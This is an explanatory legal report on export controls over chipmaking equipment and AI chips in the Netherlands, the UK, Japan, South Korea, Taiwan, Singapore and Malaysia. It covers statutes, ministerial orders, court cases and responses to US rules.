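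### The Dutch controls on chipmaking machines

The Netherlands used Article 9 in 2023 to control exports of chipmaking machines. After talks with the United States and with Japan, which adopted its own controls on machines, the Dutch trade minister issued the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, the official gazette, 2023), which took effect on 1 September. ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, were already on the common list. The new regulation added less advanced ones, starting with the NXT:2000i, and also affected the toolmaker ASM, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*.

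Article 9 allowed a national control, and an existing Dutch decree on strategic goods let ministers create a control list by regulation, so the minister did not need a new act of parliament. The Dutch government told parliament that other member states could then follow its list, but doubted many would do so soon because few countries have this equipment.

The public security argument is indirect because a lithography machine is not a weapon. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) argued that the machines help make advanced chips, that those chips can make a key contribution to certain military applications, and that the Netherlands has an "extra responsibility". The regulation does not name China and applies to every destination outside the EU. Baker McKenzie points out that ASML can still ship to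 a factory in Germany without a licence.

Later ministers extended the list twice:

- In September 2024 the government added more lithography machines. It stressed in the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that it would assess each application separately and was not banning exports. BIS had required American licences for two of the models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, since 2023, and ASML said it would now apply to the Dutch government for them instead.
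- In April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment, which the Dutch government's *Klever* (2025) describes as a very limited number of technologies. The Staatscourant (2025) shows that the minister also added a second legal basis, the Strategic Services Act.

Article 9 would have let the Netherlands control chips instead of machines, as Finland's list shows. The Dutch choice makes sense because Dutch companies make machines that chip factories cannot easily replace, while the leading AI chips come from elsewhere. A Dutch control on AI chips would have covered mainly the few that distributors resell from the Netherlands. By controlling the machines, the Dutch government could limit how many advanced chips China makes for itself.

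The United States has continued to press the Netherlands over its export controls. Reuters reported in 2023 that the United States was dissatisfied with the Dutch rules. At the end of that year the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for two ASML models, and Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked ASML to cancel some deliveries. BIS's 2024 rule on foreign machines exempts Dutch exports, which gives the Dutch government a reason to keep its controls close to American ones. The MATCH Act would strengthen that reason.

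### Nexperia and the Goods Availability Act

On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government used a very different law against Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple components, such as diodes and transistors, that carmakers buy in huge numbers. These fall far below any AI chip performance threshold, so an export licence requirement based on performance would not have affected them.

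The economy minister, Vincent Karremans, relied on the Goods Availability Act of 1952, a Cold War law meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. He cited serious failures in how the company was run and a risk that Europe would lose its products and know-how. His order let him block or reverse company decisions for a year, although normal production could continue. No minister had used the act this way before. Export law would have let him stop particular goods from leaving the EU, but it would not have let him control what the owner did with the factories, staff and patents.

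A week later, an Amsterdam court granted a request from Nexperia's managers to suspend the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech. By then China had blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, where the company packages most of its chips. Carmakers in Europe and Japan warned of shortages, and Honda cut production. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November after talks with Chinese officials. The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 it ordered an investigation into how the company had been run.

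American law was part of the background to the Dutch order. BIS had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and the day before the order it published a rule that extended such listings to majority-owned companies and would have covered Nexperia. Court documents show that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive to get an exemption. Karremans denied acting under American pressure.

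An old emergency law gave the Dutch government a legal basis for controlling the company in Nijmegen, but China could stop most of the finished chips from leaving its territory. A government might therefore hesitate to use such a law this way again.

### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before the 2021 regulation took effect and kept the earlier *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) as domestic law in Great Britain. The UK government's *New dual use regulation EU 2021/821* (2021) explains that the newer regulation applies directly in Northern Ireland. An exporter in Belfast therefore has to check the EU's current list, including its AI chip entries, while one in Manchester uses the British lists.

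The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers control exports of goods, transfers of technology, technical assistance and trade between foreign countries. It limits these controls to certain purposes, which do not include shielding British companies from competition. Ministers can use them to carry out international obligations, or to control items whose export or use could harm national security, damage peace and stability abroad, or contribute to human rights abuses, terrorism or serious crime.

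Within those limits, ministers can change the lists through secondary legislation, which they make under powers Parliament has already granted. In 2024 they amended the Export Control Order 2008 to require licences, from 1 April, for more items in several emerging technologies, including advanced semiconductors and quantum computing. The UK did not need Wassenaar's agreement, because the 2002 act allows controls on national security grounds alone. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* reports that the UK has since moved to replace these national entries with ones similar to the EU's.

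In 2022 the UK added China to the countries covered by its military end-use control, so officials can require a licence for an unlisted item without having to decide whether the 1989 declaration was a legal embargo.

The 2002 act could probably support some control on renting chips. It defines technical assistance broadly, as services that someone could use in connection with developing, producing or using goods or technology. Selling computing power to a foreign weapons designer would fit that definition. Ministers would still need to make an order and show that ordinary commercial rentals could cause one of the harms in the act.

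### Foreign goods, foreign owners and the courts

European governments claim much less power over events abroad than the United States does. If a factory in Shanghai uses an ASML machine to make a processor and sells it to a buyer in Pakistan, EU law does not cover the sale, because the EU has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The EU does regulate some conduct abroad by its own residents, such as a German engineer who helps with a missile programme, much as the United States regulates US persons.

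EU export law also does not base licence requirements on where a company is headquartered. Suppose the German subsidiary of a Beijing company buys 100 H200s from a distributor in Rotterdam. The chips stay inside the EU, so the distributor normally needs no European licence unless it or the authorities know that the final destination is outside the EU. Under American rules, the same sale needs a licence because the buyer's parent is in China. European officials can still consider ownership when they assess an export licence, as a sign that the buyer might pass on the goods.

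A European company may therefore have to follow American rules that its own government has not adopted. For example, a data centre in Finland that rents 800 H200s to Chinese companies is above BIS's threshold for remote access, but Finnish law probably requires nothing of it. The EU's "blocking statute" forbids companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but it does not cover the chip rules.

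Courts have a larger role in Europe. A Dutch exporter that is refused a licence can object to the ministry and then appeal to a court. It can argue that the minister misread the facts or that the national list goes beyond public security. In *Leifer*, the Court of Justice told national judges to check that a restriction was suitable and necessary, but left governments some discretion. An exporter can also argue in a national court that the Commission exceeded its powers under Article 17. Only the Court of Justice can declare an EU regulation invalid, so a national judge with serious doubts would have to refer the question to it.

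British courts can also quash secondary legislation that goes beyond the purposes in the 2002 act, and they have let campaigners challenge export licences. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully in licensing arms for Saudi Arabia without assessing whether its past air strikes in Yemen had broken the laws of war. The government reassessed the evidence and resumed licensing the next year. In 2025 the High Court rejected a challenge over parts for F-35 fighter jets that could reach Israel, saying the decision was for ministers and Parliament.

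European judges can also be cautious about security decisions. But Changji Esquel had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory prohibition, while a European exporter can ask a court to decide whether the government had good enough reasons. If ASML challenged a licence refusal, a Dutch judge could ask whether there was enough evidence that the machine threatened public security.

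## Asian law: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia

Japan's controls on chipmaking machines took effect on 23 July 2023, about six weeks before the Dutch ones. In both countries a ministry made the change by amending its own rules, without a vote in parliament. Taiwan and South Korea, which together make most of the world's advanced processors and memory, also have export laws that let a ministry add items to the control list. Companies in Singapore and Malaysia buy, ship and house AI chips made elsewhere, and the catch-all clauses in those countries' export laws concern weapons of mass destruction.

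### Japan

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 requires a licence to export goods that the cabinet has designated because their export could hinder the maintenance of international peace and security. A parallel article covers technology. The test does not depend on an embargo or a particular weapon. The trade ministry, METI, takes a similarly broad view. Its *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) warns that advanced items can destabilise the international situation if they reach countries that develop weapons.

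The act did not originally contain this test. In the 1960s the government refused licences for some goods that Japanese companies wanted to show at trade exhibitions in Beijing and Shanghai. It was following COCOM, the group through which Western countries coordinated their Cold War export limits. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court held the refusal unlawful because the act allowed export restrictions only for economic reasons, though it awarded no damages. The Diet, Japan's parliament, added the words about peace and security in 1987, after Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers.

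Two orders under the act list the controlled items. The cabinet's Export Trade Control Order names categories of goods, and METI's *Ministerial Order specifying goods and technologies* (1991) sets the technical specifications. The cabinet's categories already included chipmaking equipment in 2023, so METI needed to amend only its own order. It added 23 types of equipment: 11 for depositing thin films, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. METI took public comments for a month before making the change, whereas BIS put its October 2022 rule into force before taking comments.

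The amendment does not name any country. Exporters can use simplified licences for 42 destinations, including the United States, but need an individual licence for each export to China. China's commerce ministry called the measure an abuse of export controls.

An earlier dispute had shown how much discretion the act gives METI. In July 2019 the ministry began requiring individual licences to export three materials for making chips and displays to South Korea. It cited a loss of trust and weaknesses in South Korea's own controls. The South Korean government saw the move as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers, and complained to the World Trade Organization. It dropped the case in 2023, when relations improved, so no panel ruled on whether security was the real reason.

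Japan has since extended its controls on chips themselves. According to Timewell, which sells export compliance software, a cabinet order that took effect on 28 May 2025 added items linked to advanced semiconductors and quantum computing. Another order, issued that November and phased in by February 2026, revised the specifications for integrated circuits. The Diet's 2026 amendment to the act did not change the control list.

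Japan's catch-all rules changed on 9 October 2025. Unlisted goods now fall into two groups, and the higher-risk group includes certain semiconductors, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). Previously, an exporter sending such goods to China needed a licence on conventional weapons grounds only if METI had told it to apply. It must now also apply if it knows that the goods are for developing or making conventional weapons. Japan therefore avoids the EU's difficulty over whether China counts as a country under an arms embargo. METI can also tell exporters to apply for a licence when they ship to Japan's most trusted partners, in case a buyer there plans to pass the goods on.

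The government did need a new statute for aims that have little to do with exports. A licensing law cannot pay a company to make more chips or keep a patent application secret. The Economic Security Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in May 2022, gave the government power to:

- support supplies of critical products, which have included semiconductors since December 2022;
- screen important equipment before companies install it in infrastructure such as power grids and telecommunications networks;
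- fund research into sensitive technologies;
- withhold publication of certain patent applications.

The 2022 act would cover a Japanese power company's plan to install a Chinese control system. The 1949 act's export licences would not apply because nothing would leave Japan.

### South Korea

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires the trade minister to publish a list of "strategic items" whose export must be restricted for international peace and national security. The act used to tie that list to the international control regimes, which became a problem when Russia's veto stopped the Wassenaar Arrangement from adding new technologies.

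South Korea's National Assembly amended the act in 2024 so that the minister could also follow multilateral cooperation equivalent to the export control regimes. The European Commission reached a similar result the next year by interpreting existing text. South Korea's approach is easier to defend because the legislature approved it, but the new wording still assumes that several governments are acting together, so a control that South Korea devised alone would fit it poorly.

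South Korea requires a catch-all licence for unlisted goods likely to end up in weapons of mass destruction, missiles or conventional weapons. The National Assembly expressly added conventional weapons to the Foreign Trade Act in 2020, partly to answer Japan's criticism the year before.

The 2024 amendment gives the minister a sound basis for listing AI chips if enough partners do the same. In practice, American law has been the main limit on what South Korean companies sell to China. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which BIS brought under its foreign direct product rule in December 2024. Both also run memory factories in China. In August 2025 BIS withdrew the standing permission that let those factories receive American equipment and replaced it with yearly approvals.

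South Korea protects the knowledge behind its memory chips more directly. Under a 2006 law on industrial technology, the government designates "national core technologies", including advanced memory processes. Companies need approval to transfer them abroad if the state helped pay for the research, and must otherwise report the transfer. Selling finished memory does not count as a transfer. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory technology to the Chinese chipmaker CXMT.

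### Taiwan

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act lets the economy ministry require permits for "strategic high-tech commodities" to protect national security or carry out international cooperation and agreements. The ministry publishes the list by notice, without legislative approval. Taiwan is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it cannot vote on the group's control lists. It adopts them voluntarily, mainly through the EU's list. Unlisted goods also need a permit if they could help make weapons.

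Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs keeps a list of foreign companies and organisations, much like the American Entity List. On 10 June 2025 it added 601 names from China, Russia, Iran, Pakistan and Myanmar, including Huawei and SMIC. Taiwanese exporters now need a permit to send strategic goods to either company.

The listing changed little for foundries at first. TSMC had stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020 because of American rules, and SMIC is its competitor. The listing matters more to Taiwanese suppliers of chemicals, materials and equipment, and it gives prosecutors in Taipei a domestic rule to apply if American policy changes. It would not have stopped TSMC from supplying Sophgo, because a listing covers only the companies it names. BIS's foundry presumption deals with such cases much better.

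The ministry's power is broad enough to be used in diplomatic disputes. In September 2025 the ministry, citing national security, announced permit requirements for 47 chip products going to South Africa, which had demanded that Taiwan move its representative office out of the capital. The ministry suspended the measure within days.

Taiwan needed new legislation to prevent the theft of chip technology. A 2022 amendment to its National Security Act made it a crime to obtain "national core key technologies" for a foreign power, punishable by up to 12 years in prison. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three people under the act over secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre process.

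### Singapore's refusal to enforce other countries' controls

Singapore controls exports under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002, and a minister sets the list of controlled goods by order. According to a government presentation, *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls* (2024), the 2024 order drew on the Wassenaar munitions list and the EU's 2023 list, which had no entry based on AI performance. The catch-all clause covers unlisted goods only if someone is likely to use them for weapons of mass destruction, as Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview* explains. It would not cover an Nvidia H200 chip shipped to a Chinese online retailer.

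Ministers have used this structure to explain what they will and will not do. Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that the American chip rules were unilateral and that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce them (Singapore's MTI, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls*, 2025). He said companies should still take such rules into account where they apply. On the same day Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, said 200 countries could each issue unilateral measures, and that Singapore would enforce measures agreed multilaterally (Singapore's MFA, *Oral Reply to Supplementary Question*, 2025). Both ministers said Singapore would act against companies that used deception to evade controls.

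On 26 February 2025 Singapore police raided 22 locations after an anonymous tip-off, and the next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone through Singapore to Malaysia. Prosecutors say the buyers lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus about who would use the servers. K. Shanmugam, the law and home affairs minister, said that a false statement made in Singapore about the servers' destination is a crime under Singapore law (AsiaOne, *Alleged fraud involving Nvidia chips*).

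American law matters indirectly here, because suppliers ask who the end user is largely to avoid being punished by BIS for selling to the wrong one. A buyer who answers falsely commits fraud against the supplier, and Singapore can prosecute that fraud without deciding whether anyone broke an American rule. Prosecutors may not need to prove that the servers reached China, which helps because Shanmugam admitted that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked Malaysia and the United States for information (CNA, *Probe on Nvidia exports*).

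In July 2026 prosecutors charged four more companies, three of them from the Aperia group, and police barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chips case*). In November prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies with acquiring the proceeds of crime. The two companies had bought 917 servers, worth more than US$100 million, from Aperia in 41 transactions, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. Prosecutors allege that they had reason to believe the servers came from Aperia's fraud. A buyer further down the chain can therefore face charges without having lied to Dell. Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. None of the cases appears to have reached a verdict.

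This approach depends on a lie, so a Singapore company that openly told its supplier it would rent the chips to Chinese customers would commit no fraud, though the supplier might refuse the sale. Prosecutors also have to prove the offence in a criminal court. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that police investigated Huang, the former chief executive of Megaspeed, and concluded in February 2026 that they had insufficient evidence of an offence. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role and barred her from returning. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue. Commerce could put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November without proving a crime.

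### Malaysia's permit for AI chips

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, announced that exporting, transhipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of American origin would require a permit, with immediate effect. The government relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, the catch-all clause. The legally binding text, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), is broader than the announcement in some respects and narrower in others.

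The directive is broader because it covers chips from any country, so it would also apply to a powerful Huawei processor passing through a Malaysian port. Its main category, 3U090, copies the American performance thresholds from October 2023, so it includes the H200 but not the H20.

It is narrower because it applies only when an exporter knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a "restricted activity". The act defines this as supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or taking part in transactions with people who do. The exporter must notify the ministry 30 days in advance, and the ministry then decides whether the shipment may go ahead with a permit.

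A company in Johor that wanted to resell 100 H200s to a Shanghai retailer for running the retailer's website would need a permit under the announcement, but under the wording of section 12 it probably would not have to notify anyone. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) reads the directive this way, and Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* questions how closely officials will examine sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

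The ministry appears to want a wider rule. In its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, it asks exporters to submit an assessment form whenever a chip meets the specifications, or when they cannot tell whether it does, even if they do not suspect a weapons use. A company that ignored the form could argue that a guideline cannot add a duty that the act leaves out, and it would have the better case on the text. The ministry's strongest answer is the second half of the definition, because dealing with the Shanghai buyer may be a restricted activity, whatever the chips are for, if the buyer also supplies a missile programme.

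An exporter that loses that argument risks heavy penalties. A company that knowingly breaks section 12 faces a fine of up to RM20 million, and its managers face up to ten years in prison. Even an unintentional breach can cost a company RM10 million, so most exporters will probably send the form.

A permit application must also include a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin. For an H200, a refusal by BIS can therefore block the Malaysian permit as well. Singapore has avoided making its own procedure depend on American decisions in this way.

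MITI did not need parliament for any of this. Its Strategic Trade Controller had used section 12 for ball bearings in December 2024 and again for nuclear and missile-related items in August 2025 (MITI 2025). The government could also add AI chips to its list of strategic items by gazetted order. Exporters would then need a permit whatever the chips were used for, so there would be no need to argue about weapons.

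The government would not learn from either route which chips are in the country. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their users. Industry sources cited in the article estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

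### Responses to the November 2026 rule

Singapore and Malaysia are among the five countries for which BIS began requiring licences for AI chips in November 2026. Neither government challenged BIS's legal authority. Singapore's ministries said on 17 November that they were studying the measure and looking for ways to give local companies "trusted access" (The Business Times, *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*).

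Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated that Singapore does not enforce other countries' controls, but offered to help the United States check companies there. He said that most chips sold through Singapore never enter the country, and that the government knows how the chips in the country's data centres are used (HeadTopics, *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*).

Malaysia's ministers were in a weaker position. Four days before the rule came out, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he saw no law he could use against Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, if it had bought chips for its own data centres (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). That is a fair reading of section 12, which covers chips that leave or pass through the country. On 1 December he told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips,"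 and asked the United States for a list of buyers (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*).

The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November that Malaysia would comply with the American rules. The government also promised to tell data centres not to host or serve the companies that Washington had just blacklisted (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). It is unclear which Malaysian law, if any, would require a data centre to comply.

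Officials are preparing a law that would require data centres to report only processors subject to American export controls. A separate data centre bill should reach parliament in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026).

Some Malaysian politicians worry about how far this will go. Malaysia's 2025 trade agreement with the United States has an article on export controls. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports* describes the article as addressing alignment with American controls, while the trade ministry's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) describes it as a promise to cooperate, subject to Malaysian law. The difference matters most for a shipment that American law forbids and section 12 does not, such as the 100 chips for the Shanghai retailer.

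### How the five laws compare

| Government | Statute | Test for control | Main measure on chips or tools | Did the legislature act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | International peace and security | 2023 ministerial order on 23 types of equipment | No |
| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act | Peace and security, in line with international regimes or equivalent cooperation | Trade minister's list | Yes, in 2024, to allow controls beyond the regimes |
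| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | National security or international cooperation | June 2025 listing of Huawei and SMIC | No |
| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act | Listed goods, or a weapons-of-mass-destruction use | Fraud charges under general criminal law | No |
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act | Listed goods, or a weapons-of-mass-destruction use | July 2025 directive under section 12 | No; a disclosure law is planned |

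All five legislatures have delegated the control list to ministers or officials, who can add a chip in weeks if they can justify it under the statute. All five laws also have a catch-all clause, but some clauses are broader than others. Japan and South Korea can apply theirs to exports that could contribute to conventional weapons, which makes it easier to stop a chip going to an ordinary military buyer. In Singapore and Malaysia, the government has to link the chip to weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them.

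None of the five statutes singles out China. Japan's 2023 order applies to every destination, but officials treat destinations differently when they license exports, and Taiwan names companies. Neutral wording lets a government say that it is not taking sides, as Balakrishnan did when he told parliament that Singapore must say the same thing in Beijing and Washington. It also lets licensing officials relax a control without changing the law.

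The governments depend on multilateral lists to very different degrees. Japan and Taiwan can act on their own view of security, South Korea needs partners, and Singapore has chosen to enforce only rules that have multilateral agreement. The EU's decision to list AI chips in November 2025 could complicate Singapore's policy. If Singapore copies a newer EU list in full, exporting an H200 from Singapore would require a permit under its own law. But the EU added those chips because the multilateral groups could not agree on them, so Singapore could leave them out without contradicting that policy.

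These laws apply to foreign-made goods that are in the government's territory or leaving it. None of the five governments has an equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule. If a Chinese factory uses a Tokyo Electron machine to make an AI chip and sells the chip to Russia, Japanese export law does not cover the sale.

Renting out computing power is largely outside all five export laws, which cover goods and the transfer of listed technology. The rules on brokering come closest to covering it. Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* defined a broker as someone who arranges a sale or "buys, sells or supplies" items, and an official could try to argue that a rental is a supply. The argument is weak because the customer never receives the chip, and the July 2025 directive covers only export, transhipment and transit. A data centre in Johor that rents 800 H200s to Chinese companies therefore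 apparently needs no Malaysian licence for the rental, though it does need an American one.
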